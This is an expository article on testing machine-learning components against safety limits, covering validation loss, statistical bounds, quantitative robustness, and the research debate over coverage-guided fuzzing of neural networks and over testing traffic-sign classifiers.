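# Testing trained machine-learning components for safety with coverage-guided fuzzing and quantitative symbolic execution

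## What validation loss measures and what it leaves out

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples. To make software that recognises stop signs, a training program adjusts the numbers inside a mathematical function until it gives mostly right answers on a large collection of labelled photographs. The function is often a neural network, with millions of these numbers, which are called weights. The resulting trained model is a machine-learning component, or ML component, when it does one job inside a larger system, such as reading signs for a car whose braking and steering run on other software. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017), a study of a safety standard for road vehicles, contrasts ML components with programmed components, which a person or a code generator writes in a programming language. An ML component's weights no longer change by the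 time testers receive it.

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a measure of how far the model's outputs are from the correct ones. For a model that outputs a number, a common choice is the squared error, which is the square of the difference between the output and the target. A model can do well on its training examples and badly on new ones, so developers hold some data back from training. The validation loss is the average loss over this held-out data. For a classifier, which sorts inputs into classes, developers usually also report accuracy, the share of held-out inputs it classifies correctly.

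A safety limit is another sort of thing altogether. It is a condition that every output must meet, written as an inequality, and an input whose output breaks it is a violation. Suppose a component sets the pressure of a pump, the pressure must never exceed 10, and the correct setting is 9 on each of four held-out inputs. Two candidate models behave like this:

| | Outputs | Mean squared error | Violations |
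|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Model B | 9, 9, 9, 10.5 | 0.56 | 1 |

Model A misses by 1 every time, so its squared errors average 1. Model B is exact three times out of four and misses once by 1.5, so its squared errors average 2.25 divided by 4, or about 0.56. A developer who picks the model with the lower validation loss will pick Model B, whose error of 1.5 breaks the limit.

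The score produces this result because averaging lets three perfect answers offset a dangerous one, and because squared error ignores direction. An output of 7.5 would have added as much to Model B's loss as 10.5 did, with no violation. A developer can change the score. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by an expert committee in the United States, suggests cost-sensitive learning, which gives mistakes in more harmful situations more weight during training. That should help, but a weighted average can still be low when a few outputs are bad. Bad outputs also tend to occur on rare inputs, because learning algorithms gain overall accuracy by giving up some of it there, and as Salay and colleagues point out, safety-critical situations are often rare.

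### A clean validation set

A developer can count violations on the held-out data as well as averaging the loss. Suppose 10,000 inputs produce none. If the true violation rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no violation in *n* independent inputs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 with *n* = 10,000 gives *p* ≈ 0.0003, so at 95% confidence this result rules out only rates above about 3 in 10,000. The shortcut 3/*n* is called the "rule of three" in medicine, where researchers use it to estimate an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial has suffered. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

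Even at a rate of three violations in 10,000 inputs, a component that handles 20 inputs a second, or 72,000 an hour, would produce about 22 violations an hour. The true number may well be zero, but the 10,000 clean results are not enough to tell the two cases apart.

Even this modest bound assumes, among other things, that the observations are independent. Consecutive video frames are not independent, because they show nearly the same scene. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, warns that 2,000 dependent observations can contain far less information than 2,000 independent trials. Ten thousand frames from a dozen drives may therefore contain little more information than a dozen independent observations.

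The other assumption is that inputs in use resemble the validation set. The National Academies committee gives the example of a medical imaging system that is trained on data from a university hospital's patients and is then used in a hospital that treats military veterans or a rural population. It also mentions a classifier for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. Held-out photographs from the same collection would have had the same snow, so a good validation score would not have ruled out this flaw.

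Even if the test inputs perfectly resemble those in deployment, a component can fail in ways the test missed, because it handles far more inputs once deployed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that chatbot evaluation sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. The same problem affects a component in a pump or a camera. If its violation rate is one in a million, it has a 99% chance of passing a 10,000-input test, but an 82% chance of producing at least one violation in a single day at 20 inputs a second.

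### How safety engineers see the problem

The National Academies committee compares the 97.0% accuracy of a leading image classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with a common baseline for safety-critical systems, an error rate of 10⁻⁹. The classifier's 3% error rate is 30 million times higher. The comparison is rough because the committee gives no unit for the baseline, and a rate per hour is a very different requirement from a rate per image. If the baseline is a rate per input, then by the rule of three, demonstrating it by plain testing would require three billion independent inputs without a violation, or nearly five years of continuous running at 20 inputs a second.

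The committee concludes that existing machine-learning methods cannot close this gap alone, and that engineers must design systems that stay safe when a component makes an error. A car might carry radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) in case its camera software fails, or slow down when that software reports high uncertainty.

Safety engineers start from harm, whereas machine-learning developers more often start from a dataset and a score. The National Academies committee defines risk as a function of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is. Safety engineers try to push that risk below a level that society will tolerate, and they set targets for each part of the system to get there. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the committee, told Frueh (2025), in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, that the contrast is between average-case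 accuracy and worst-case accuracy in the areas of highest risk. George Pappas, who chaired the committee, added that safety engineers narrow the conditions in which a system may operate until it performs well enough, whereas machine-learning researchers want models that work everywhere.

A conventional component comes with a written specification of what it must do, whereas an ML component has only training examples, which never cover every possible input. Salay and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a full specification for recognising a pedestrian, but they suggest partial ones. For example, a developer could check a trained model against the rule that no pedestrian is taller than nine feet. A safety limit is also a partial specification. It leaves most of the component's behaviour undescribed, but it gives a tester a specific violation to look for.

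Such a tester still learns only about the component. The textbook chapter *Safety* treats accuracy and robustness as parts of reliability, and safety as a property of the whole system, because a wrong output does harm only through what other parts, or people, do with it. It uses an example from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A release valve can make the tank safer even with thinner walls.

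### Fuzzing, symbolic execution and model counting

The techniques for finding violations come from ordinary software testing. Fuzzing, the simplest, began in 1988, when Barton Miller of the University of Wisconsin-Madison was working from home over a telephone line during a thunderstorm. The storm added stray characters to what he typed, and the programs that received them kept crashing. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) deliberately fed random characters to 88 standard programs, including editors and mail readers, on several versions of the UNIX operating system. Between a quarter and a third of the programs on each version crashed or hung.

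Every test needs an oracle, a rule that decides whether an output is acceptable. Their crude oracle accepted anything short of a crash or a hang. *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025) points out that a compiler would pass by this rule even if it answered a Java program with the Gettysburg Address in Latin. Many modern fuzzers use coverage-guided fuzzing, which alters existing inputs, called seeds, and keeps the altered ones that make the program run code it had not run before. Coverage is the share of the code that the tests have run. Google's OSS-Fuzz service has reported tens of thousands of bugs in open-source software since 2016, according to Kilian and Ingram's *From Finding to Fixing* (2026). However, GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes three long-enrolled projects in which critical bugs survived for years.

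Symbolic execution, which James King of IBM described in 1976, runs a program with symbols in place of specific input values. For example, a booking program for school outings might accept 0 to 9 adults, *a*, and 0 to 9 children, *c*, and calculate the number of children per adult, *c*/*a*, for any party of six or more. When the program checks the size of the party, symbolic execution follows both branches, recording *a* + *c* ≥ 6 for one and *a* + *c* < 6 for the other. The constraints collected along a path make up its path condition. On the first path, the program divides by *a*, so it crashes if *a* = 0. A constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of constraints, then looks for a booking with *a* + *c* ≥ 6 and *a* = 0, and finds one with no adults and seven children. If the solver had shown that no such booking exists, that would have proved that this crash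 cannot happen. Random testing could prove this only by trying every input.

Model counting finds the number of solutions to the same constraints ("model" is the logician's word for a solution, not a trained model). Here *a* must be 0 and *c* can be 6, 7, 8 or 9, so 4 of the 100 possible bookings crash the program. Larger problems have too many solutions to list one by one, and counting them is as much a topic in the theory of computation as in software testing. Leslie Valiant showed in 1979 that counting solutions can be very hard even where finding one is easy.

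### Three quantities

The booking program also illustrates three numbers that are easy to confuse. The first is the number of violations found, which depends on the program, how long the fuzzer runs and which seeds the tester chooses. A brief run might report two crashing inputs, and a longer one might report all four. The second is the share of the region that is unsafe, which is 4 in 100 regardless of who does the testing. The third is the probability of a violation in use, which depends on who makes the bookings. A summer camp that leaves its staff off the form may see the crash every morning, while a school that always sends teachers will never see it.

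Reliability engineers call the distribution of inputs that a system meets in use its operational profile. Write *P*(*x*) for the probability of input *x* under that profile, and let *O*(*x*) be 1 if *x* is a violation and 0 if not. The probability of a violation on the next input is then

Σ *O*(*x*) *P*(*x*),

with the sum running over all possible inputs. If every input is equally likely, this reduces to the unsafe share. In practice inputs are almost never equally likely, and a count, however exact, supplies only the *O* half of the formula.

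Zhao gives an old example of how far the first number can differ from the third. In a study of nine large IBM software products, about a third of the observed bugs were of a kind that each caused a failure, on average, about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such bugs lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single bug that appears every five years lowers it by 0.2. Zhao therefore separates testing that hunts for bugs from testing that assesses reliability, and compares them to driving lessons and the driving test. An instructor goes back over whatever the learner does badly, while an examiner wants a fair sample of ordinary driving. Fuzzing is like the lesson because it is designed to seek out failures, so the fraction of its inputs that fail doesn't estimate how often the component will fail on the road.

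For classifiers, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) starts with the proportion of inputs near a known input that the classifier gets wrong, then uses the operational profile to get the probability of misclassifying a random input in use. The second step needs a good deal of extra information, which may be one reason so much research covers only the first.

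### Why ask "how many"?

A classifier's output is a label, so there is often no number to hold against a limit. Researchers have mostly checked a substitute called local robustness. Take an input *x* that the model *f* classifies correctly, choose a distance ε, and require every input *x*′ closer to *x* than ε to get the same class:

*d*(*x*, *x*′) < ε ⇒ *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*′).

The condition often fails. In one well-known case, the image classifier AlexNet correctly labelled a photograph of a school bus, but labelled it an ostrich after someone added a pattern too faint for a person to notice.

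Local robustness is a yes-or-no property, and *The Case for Scalable Quantitative Neural Network Analysis* (Downing and Bultan, 2023) argues that this is the wrong kind of answer in many applications. Its main example is the self-driving car. Only a car that does not move can never crash, so people ask how often a car crashes and how that compares with a human driver. Any system for reading lane markings will eventually fail in heavy rain, as people do. Calling every candidate network "not robust" to rain is therefore accurate but doesn't help a buyer choose between them.

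So they would count. Let the perturbation region be all the inputs within the chosen distance of *x*, and the robust set those that keep the class of *x*. Quantitative robustness is then

*R* = |robust set| / |perturbation region|,

which runs from 0 to 1. Two networks that both fail the yes-or-no check might score 0.7 and 0.9999. Measuring the distance from *x* to the nearest misclassified input would not do instead, because two networks can have their nearest misclassified input equally far away while one has a handful of them and the other has thousands.

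This is a convincing argument for a better way of comparing networks, but it leaves a gap between *R* and the likelihood of a crash. *R* gives equal weight to every altered image in the region, while rain produces some alterations more often than others. Most of the images in such a region look like faint static, which a camera on a wet road may never record. So *R* is the second of the three quantities, and the car examples are about the third.

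Calculating *R* is hard too. If each pixel of a 28-by-28 greyscale image can stay the same or become one step lighter or darker, the region contains 3⁷⁸⁴ images, a number with 375 digits. Testers can run a random sample of them through the network, which works even for very large networks and soon gives a fair estimate when misclassified inputs are common. If the sample contains none, testers have only the rule of three to rely on and can't tell a fully robust region from a nearly robust one. Symbolic methods can, because they analyze the whole region at once and give sound bounds, which are proven limits with no statistical error. But Downing and Bultan concede that these methods are difficult to scale to networks of realistic size. Measuring the volume of the unsafe part also treats inputs as continuous, which only approximates the values a computer stores, and counting those values exactly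 is even harder. Downing and Bultan propose combining the two approaches, using sampling where misclassified inputs are common and symbolic analysis where they are few or absent.

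## Image classifiers: does activating more neurons find more faults?

Coverage-guided fuzzing suits ordinary programs because a bug in a line of code cannot cause a failure until some test runs that line. Code coverage is a poor guide for testing neural networks, because a network performs much the same multiplications and additions on every input. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) tested this in *DeepXplore* on 15 networks, including image classifiers, steering networks for cars and malware detectors. Ten randomly chosen inputs ran all the code in every network, so a fuzzer guided by code coverage would soon have had no new code to reach.

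Pei and colleagues instead measured neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input. A neuron is a unit that combines numbers from the network's previous layer into a single number, its output. The ten inputs that ran all the code activated at most about a third of the neurons in any network, and at most 1.5% in the ImageNet classifiers.

The reasoning is that different neurons respond to different features. Pei and colleagues imagine a network that sorts pictures into faces and cars, with one neuron for noses and another for the colour red. Few photographs show a red nose, so ordinary testing would probably miss the fault if the network mistook clowns for cars. The example illustrates a rare fault well, but it is weak support for neuron coverage, which counts neurons one at a time. Photographs of a pale nose and a red car already cover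 both neurons, so adding a photograph of a clown would not increase coverage.

DeepXplore, their tool, searches for pictures on which similar networks disagree. It starts with a picture *x* that all the networks put in the same class *c*, picks one network *j* at random, and changes the picture so as to increase

Σ *F*ₖ(*x*)[*c*] − λ₁ *F*ⱼ(*x*)[*c*] + λ₂ *f*ₙ(*x*),

with the sum running over all the networks except *j*. Here *F*ₖ(*x*)[*c*] is the probability that network *k* gives to class *c*, and *f*ₙ(*x*) is the output of a neuron that no test has activated yet. The first two terms push network *j* away from the class while holding the others to it, the last term raises coverage, and the two λs set the balance. DeepXplore calculates the gradient of this sum, which gives the effect of a small change in each pixel, and follows it uphill in small steps. If the networks end up disagreeing,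 at least one is wrong, so nobody has to label the new picture. Starting from 2,000 seeds, the tool found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements for each network. In one of them, a steering network that had correctly turned left turned right, into a guardrail, when DeepXplore darkened the scene slightly.

DeepXplore does not feed its new pictures back into the search, so it isn't a fuzzer in the usual sense. Coverage-guided fuzzers for neural networks appeared in 2018, with *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) and *DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018). *DeepHunter* took most of its coverage measures from *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018), which had split neuron coverage into several finer measures.

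### The fuzzing loop

DeepHunter starts with pictures that the network classifies correctly. A network can process many pictures at once, so the fuzzer stores them in batches, and each round begins with the choice of a batch. Write *f*(*B*) for the number of times the fuzzer has already used batch *B*. Its chance of selection is

*P*(*B*) = 1 − *f*(*B*)/γ, if *f*(*B*) < (1 − *p*ₘᵢₙ)γ,

*P*(*B*) = *p*ₘᵢₙ, otherwise,

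where the tester sets γ and *p*ₘᵢₙ. With γ = 20 and *p*ₘᵢₙ = 0.1, a new batch has a value of 1, a batch used 10 times has 0.5, and a batch used 18 times or more has 0.1. The condition on the first line matters, because without it a batch used 30 times would get a "probability" of −0.5. Several new batches can have a value of 1 together, so *P* makes sense as the chance of accepting a batch that comes up, and not as a share of a total. TensorFuzz favours newcomers more steeply. An input's chance of selection falls by a factor of about 2.7 for each unit of time since it joined the pool.

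Next, the fuzzer alters pictures from the chosen batch. DeepHunter can do this in eight ways: four change pixel values (contrast, brightness, blur and noise), and four change the geometry (shifting, scaling, shearing and rotating). The fuzzer makes more attempts on pictures that have changed little so far, because they have more room to change.

The fuzzer then runs the network on the altered picture. Its oracle requires the picture to get the same class as the original, which is only right if the picture still shows the same thing. Turning a 6 upside down, for example, makes it a 9. DeepHunter therefore allows only one geometric change across all the mutations that produce a picture. It also requires either that fewer than a set share of the pixels change, by any amount, or that any number of them change, each by less than a set fraction of the range from black to white. Xie and colleagues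 assume that pictures within these limits keep their meaning. When one does not, the fuzzer records a fault even though a person might have given the same answer as the network.

The fuzzer adds images that reveal a fault to a list of results and does not return them to the pool. It groups the remaining images into a new batch, which it keeps for later rounds if the batch raises coverage. Changes to an image can therefore build up over many rounds, but only while the resulting batches keep raising coverage, and which changes do so depends on the coverage measure.

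### Measuring coverage by hand

Take a network with a single layer of three neurons, each of which gave outputs between 0 and 4 on the training data. A tester runs two inputs:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Input B | 4.6 | 2.7 | 0.4 |

With a threshold of 1, Input A activates neuron 2, and Input B activates neurons 1 and 2. Neither activates neuron 3, so neuron coverage is 2/3. (The formula printed in *DeepXplore* requires a neuron to exceed the threshold on every input, which would give 1/3, but the text around it makes clear that one input is enough.)

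DeepGauge's *k*-multisection coverage divides each neuron's training range into *k* equal sections and counts how many of them the tests reach:

(sections reached, added up over all neurons) / (*k* × number of neurons).

With *k* = 4, the sections run from 0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4. Neuron 1's output of 0.5 falls in its first section, but its other output, 4.6, is outside the range and does not count. Both of neuron 2's outputs fall in its third section, and both of neuron 3's fall in its first. The tests reach 3 of the 12 sections, so coverage is 1/4.

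Two other measures count only outputs beyond the training range. Ma and colleagues call these corner cases, and reason that defects may lie there because the training data never produced such outputs. Each neuron has two of these regions, one above its range and one below, and boundary coverage is the share of regions that the tests reach. In the example, the output of 4.6 reaches one of the six regions, so boundary coverage is 1/6. Strong activation coverage counts only the upper regions, so it is 1/3. Top-*k* coverage ignores the ranges and measures the share of neurons that rank among the *k* most active in their layer on at least one input. With *k* = 1, it is 2/3, because neuron 2 is the most active on Input A and neuron 1 on Input B.

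Odena and Goodfellow rejected measures that treat neurons separately, because a few inputs can satisfy them. They cite an experiment in which 25 randomly chosen pictures from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, brought neuron coverage close to 100%. In DeepXplore's tests, all 10,000 of MNIST's test pictures reached only 58% to 84%, depending on the network. The gap is probably due largely to the choice of threshold, which would be a weakness in a measure of thoroughness.

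TensorFuzz instead treats the outputs of a chosen set of neurons as a point, and counts an input as new if its point is more than a distance *L* from every stored point. Inputs A and B are about 4.1 apart, so with *L* = 1 the second would count as new. This measure can count the clown as new because the combination of a familiar nose and a familiar red can still be unfamiliar.

Suppose that the network misclassifies a third input, with outputs of 0.6, 2.4 and 0.1. This is a fault, but it does not increase any of these measures. In a program, a test must run the faulty line to find the bug. A network's faults need not involve neurons, sections or distances that earlier tests missed, so experiments are needed to determine whether increasing coverage finds more faults.

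### The early evidence

TensorFuzz has the cleanest early experiments because they include a control. Odena and Goodfellow deliberately wrote part of a digit classifier's calculation badly, so that rare inputs would produce a "not a number" error instead of a result, and trained the classifier to 98% validation accuracy. No picture in MNIST triggered the error. The fuzzer found an input that triggered it in each of ten runs, while random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples each.

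In a second experiment, TensorFuzz compared a classifier that used 32-bit numbers with a copy cut to 16 bits, as engineers often do to save memory. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 test pictures. For about 70% of the pictures it tried, the fuzzer found an altered version on which they disagreed, while random search with the same number of alterations found none. The fuzzer could change each pixel by up to 0.4, which is a large change if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do. These results are good evidence for guiding the search with some kind of feedback, but not for neuron coverage in particular, because TensorFuzz uses distances between activations and often needs only the last layer or two of the network.

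The case for counting neurons was weaker from the start. Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore three times with its coverage term and three times without it. The term reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14% but raised their "diversity" by 7% to 30%. They considered this the better outcome because many disagreements can share one cause. However, they defined diversity as the average total pixel change from the seed, so a higher score may mean only that the tool altered the same pictures more heavily.

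Ma and colleagues tested DeepGauge's measures with adversarial examples, which are pictures that an attacker has altered slightly to fool a network. They added 10,000 of these to MNIST's 10,000 test pictures, and coverage generally rose. On LeNet-4, a small network, one attack raised boundary coverage from 9.1% to 16.2%. Ma and colleagues inferred that higher coverage may mean a better chance of finding defects. But coverage can never fall when a tester adds inputs, and they did not compare the rise with the effect of adding 10,000 more ordinary pictures. Another attack, which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner designed to need only tiny changes, reached no new upper region in LeNet-4 with its 10,000 pictures, leaving strong activation coverage unchanged at 13.5%.

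DeepHunter compares the measures more directly. Xie and colleagues fuzzed seven networks, from small digit readers to large ImageNet classifiers, for 24 hours under each measure. They added bottom-*k* coverage, which is top-*k* coverage for the least active neurons.

| Measure guiding DeepHunter | Average coverage at start | Average coverage at end | Faulty pictures found, all networks |
|---|---|---|---|
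| Neuron coverage | 28.3% | 33.9% | 19,500 |
| *k*-multisection | 28.8% | 75.8% | 34,600 |
| Boundary | 0.4% | 10.8% | 49,000 |
| Strong activation | 0.2% | 12.3% | 49,400 |
| Top-*k* | 41.4% | 45.6% | 49,500 |
| Bottom-*k* | 28.2% | 32.2% | 54,200 |

Larger gains in coverage did not correspond to more faults found here, though a percentage point of one measure is not equivalent to a point of another. Bottom-*k* coverage rose by only 4 points but led to the most faults, while multisection coverage rose by 47 points and ranked second to last. The ranking also depends on the network. On the three digit-recognition networks, plain neuron coverage led to 14,500 faulty pictures and multisection coverage to 2,400, but on the four larger networks they led to 5,000 and 32,200. All these totals count distinct pictures rather than distinct causes, and Xie and colleagues did not compare the measures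 with the same fuzzer running without coverage guidance.

On ResNet-20, neuron coverage stopped rising after 24 batches. From then on the fuzzer kept no new pictures, so every picture it tried was a single alteration away from an old one, and it found no faults. Xie and colleagues explain that one cautious alteration is seldom enough to fool the network. This suggests that a rise in coverage may help partly by giving the fuzzer a reason to keep a picture, so that later alterations can build on it. A quite different criterion for keeping pictures might have worked as well. This explanation is incomplete, though, because multisection coverage kept rising on the digit classifiers and the fuzzer still found few faults.

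Whatever the value of coverage, DeepHunter also shows that fuzzing can expose differences between networks that barely appear in ordinary test accuracy. Xie and colleagues saved each of their smaller networks at three stages of training and chose seeds that all three versions classified correctly. They then fuzzed the final version and tested the earlier two on the resulting pictures that it classified correctly. For LeNet-5, a digit classifier, the earliest version scored 88.4% on the pictures found with boundary coverage and the middle version 96.9%, although their ordinary test accuracies were 98.3% and 98.9%. The gap was smaller on pictures found with plain neuron coverage, where they scored 95.4% and 97.7%.

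### The case against neuron coverage

Li and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, explained why high coverage and many faults might occur together without one causing the other. In their preliminary experiments, adversarial examples appeared almost everywhere in the finely divided space that these measures define, while natural images occupied very little of it. A tool that searches for adversarial examples will therefore find many in almost any region that coverage guides it to. They concluded that the successes credited to high coverage more likely came from the search for adversarial examples.

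In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, a much larger study, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) looked for a statistical link between coverage and robustness. They trained 25 networks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They attacked each network with three methods and retrained it on the results of each attack, which made 100 networks. For each one, they calculated eight measures of coverage, two of robustness, and 15 of how well the attacks and retraining had worked. The attacks took 1,810 hours on graphics processors, and the measurements another 4,150.

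Dong and colleagues then used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how consistently networks with higher coverage were also more robust. It is 1 if the network with higher coverage is the more robust one in every pair, −1 if it is always the less robust one, and around 0 if there is no pattern. They found only limited correlation, and concluded that raising coverage does not help make a network more robust.

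That is strong evidence against treating a coverage score as a measure of the network's quality. It is less direct evidence about fuzzing, because attacks produced the extra test pictures, not a coverage-guided search. The two robustness measures also have limits. The Lipschitz constant bounds how far the outputs can move for a given change in the input, and the CLEVER score estimates how small a change can alter the class. Neither measures quantitative robustness, which is based on the share of nearby pictures that the network gets wrong.

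*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether searching for higher neuron coverage produces better test pictures. The study added a term that rewards coverage to existing attack algorithms. Increasing coverage produced pictures that revealed fewer defects and looked less natural, and the network's answers to them favoured particular classes more strongly. This skew matters because a tester learns less about a network from a thousand digits that it misreads as 8 than from a thousand mistakes of many kinds.

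At the same conference in November 2020, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, set coverage-driven tools against gradient-based attacks. The simplest such attack changes every pixel by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction increases the network's error *J*:

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇*J*(*x*)).

A gradient-based attack uses the network's weights to work out how to alter an image, whereas a fuzzer tries alterations and checks the results. Yan and colleagues found that gradient-based methods were better at uncovering defects and at producing images for retraining networks to be more robust.

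### Faults that gradient-based retraining leaves behind

Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated this work with a larger network, higher-resolution images and more ways of generating tests. They also changed the retraining to resemble how developers improve a network in practice. Gradient-based methods again performed best.

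But the replication also supports a finding by Yan and colleagues that favours the coverage-driven tools. Developers often repair a network by adding correctly labelled adversarial examples to its training data. When the examples came from gradient-based attacks, the retrained network still failed on the pictures that coverage-driven tools had found, so a developer who relied on the attacks alone would have left those faults in place.

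Yan and colleagues attributed this to the fact that coverage-driven tools can change a picture in ways a gradient-based attack cannot, so retraining on the attack's examples would not prepare a network for those changes. Yang and colleagues tested this hypothesis along with several others. When they restricted the coverage-driven tools to changes that a gradient can guide, retraining still did not remove the faults. Something about how these tools search, and not just the changes they can make, leads them to different pictures.

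The coverage measure may not be what explains this finding. A fuzzer accumulates trial-and-error changes over many rounds, which is already very unlike following a gradient, and it might reach the same pictures if it kept inputs for some other reason. Comparing a fuzzer with an attack cannot separate the two explanations, but running the same fuzzer with the feedback on and off could, if the alterations and the number of trials stayed the same. Odena and Goodfellow's random baselines come close to this, though for numerical errors and rounding differences, not for ordinary misclassification. Under either explanation, the finding gives testers a reason to run both kinds of tool, but it does not justify reporting a coverage score as evidence of safety.

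### What else a fuzzer could cover

Some researchers have responded to the criticism by looking for something better to count. One such measure is neuron path coverage. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022), which proposes a testing method based on "excitable" neurons, describes this measure as built on the network's decision logic. It follows the groups of neurons that drive a decision from layer to layer, much as a software tester might count paths through a program instead of single lines. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) similarly identifies the neurons that matter most to the network's decisions and uses them to judge how varied a set of tests is in meaning. Both approaches avoid giving an idle neuron the same weight as a decisive one, but researchers still have to show, for both, that a fault is more likely in a combination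 nobody has tried.

Other measures compare a test input with the training data as a whole. An early one, surprise adequacy, scores an input by how unusual its pattern of neuron outputs is. One version estimates how likely the pattern would be among the training inputs, and another measures its distance from their patterns. This addresses a weakness of the older measures, which can count two neurons as covered even if they have never been active together. But a picture can be surprising because it is meaningless, so a fuzzer guided by this score may drift towards pictures no camera would take.

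A third option is to ignore the inside of the network and cover the space of its outputs. A digit classifier produces ten scores, one per class, and picks the class with the highest. Dividing each score's range into ten sections would give 10¹⁰ combinations, and 10,000 tests could reach at most one in a million of them, so a simple grid is impractical. Measuring the distance between outputs works better. When TensorFuzz tracks only the scores, which Odena and Goodfellow often found sufficient, it measures output-space coverage this way, keeping an input if its ten scores are far enough from every set it has stored.

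Measuring coverage over a classifier's outputs is useful because the oracle also uses them to detect faults. A fault is a change in which score is highest, so a search that spreads out over the scores must eventually approach the boundaries between classes, whereas one that spreads out over neurons may not. Coverage is also easier to compare between networks of very different design, because they have the same ten scores. Testers can also choose coarser and more meaningful targets, such as kinds of misclassification for traffic signs or safety limits for visual implants. The drawback is that the fuzzer can no longer distinguish two internal routes to the same wrong answer.

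In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl note that developers retrain their networks repeatedly, and that measures that depend on a network's structure, such as how many neurons the tests activate, take a lot of resources to use each time. They argue that testing gives more assurance when a tester combines these measures with others that don't depend on the network.

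The debate has since moved to the criteria proposed to replace neuron coverage. In 2023 researchers proposed a "layer-wise and distribution-aware" criterion, which looks at how the outputs of a whole layer are distributed instead of treating each neuron separately. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) critically review this criterion and its implications for coverage testing more generally in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*. Two of them, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, helped to devise surprise adequacy, so this is partly a dispute between rival measures. Researchers also continue to develop fuzzers. *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents a method that processes many inputs together and controls how far each one changes, two earlier concerns of TensorFuzz and DeepHunter. Its bibliography includes TensorFuzz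 and Harel-Canada and colleagues' critique.

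## Traffic signs: which changes of class count as faults?

DeepHunter applies the same limits to every picture, on the assumption that a picture altered within them still shows the same thing. But on a traffic sign, a small patch of pixels can distinguish a speed limit of 30 from one of 80, so if that patch changes enough, the network should output a different class.

*Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks* (Downing and Bultan, 2025) uses pictures that people have already labelled to estimate where the class should change. Its tool, MuL2, makes random changes to many correctly classified pictures and records the altered pictures that the network classifies differently. MuL2 concentrates on pictures that a network is likely to get wrong, but it doesn't use its findings to choose what to try next. It therefore does directed sampling, which Downing lists separately from coverage-guided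 fuzzing.

One test used a network with two hidden layers of 5,000 neurons, trained to recognise 58 types of Chinese street sign. Its accuracy was 98.08%. In two hours MuL2 found, among other faults, 390 altered pictures of a warning sign with an exclamation mark that the network classified as a crosswalk sign.

Downing and Bultan summarise such results with two numbers. Fault count is the number of altered pictures that changed class. Fault coverage is the number of distinct pairs of original and wrong class, such as "exclamation mark taken for crosswalk", so the 390 pictures together add only 1 to it. With *K* classes there are *K*(*K* − 1) possible pairs, or 90 for the ten digits and 3,306 for the 58 signs. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) calls these pairs "fault types" and uses them to check that a set of tests exposes more than one kind of mistake. Fault coverage counts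 every pair equally, however dangerous the confusion.

### Two ways a region can mislead

Suppose a component sorts parcels into light and heavy, with the dividing line at 10 kg, and a tester examines every weight within 1 kg of a known parcel. The region around a 9.5 kg parcel runs from 8.5 to 10.5 kg. A quarter of that region is heavy, so even a perfect component would have a quantitative robustness of only 0.75. The region around a 0.4 kg parcel runs from −0.6 to 1.4 kg, and 30% of it is below zero, which is impossible for a weight.

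Both problems occur with images. The correct class has to change somewhere between a warning sign and a crosswalk sign, and a region may extend past that point. The region may also contain images with pixels darker than black or brighter than white.

### Keeping altered pictures within range

MuL2 measures the distance between two pictures by squaring the difference at each pixel, adding up the squares and taking the square root. The region around a picture *x* is then a ball of radius *r*, containing every *x*′ with

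√(Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)²) ≤ *r*.

The tool samples only the surface of this ball, because pictures that have changed more are more likely to get a different class. This leaves out very little, since most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface. The volume of a ball in *n* dimensions grows with the *n*th power of its radius, and an MNIST digit has 784 pixels. In a ball of radius 4, only (3.99/4)⁷⁸⁴, or about 14%, of the volume lies within 3.99 of the centre, and the other 86% lies in the outermost hundredth of a unit. In a flat disc of the same radius, that outer band holds only 0.5% of the area.

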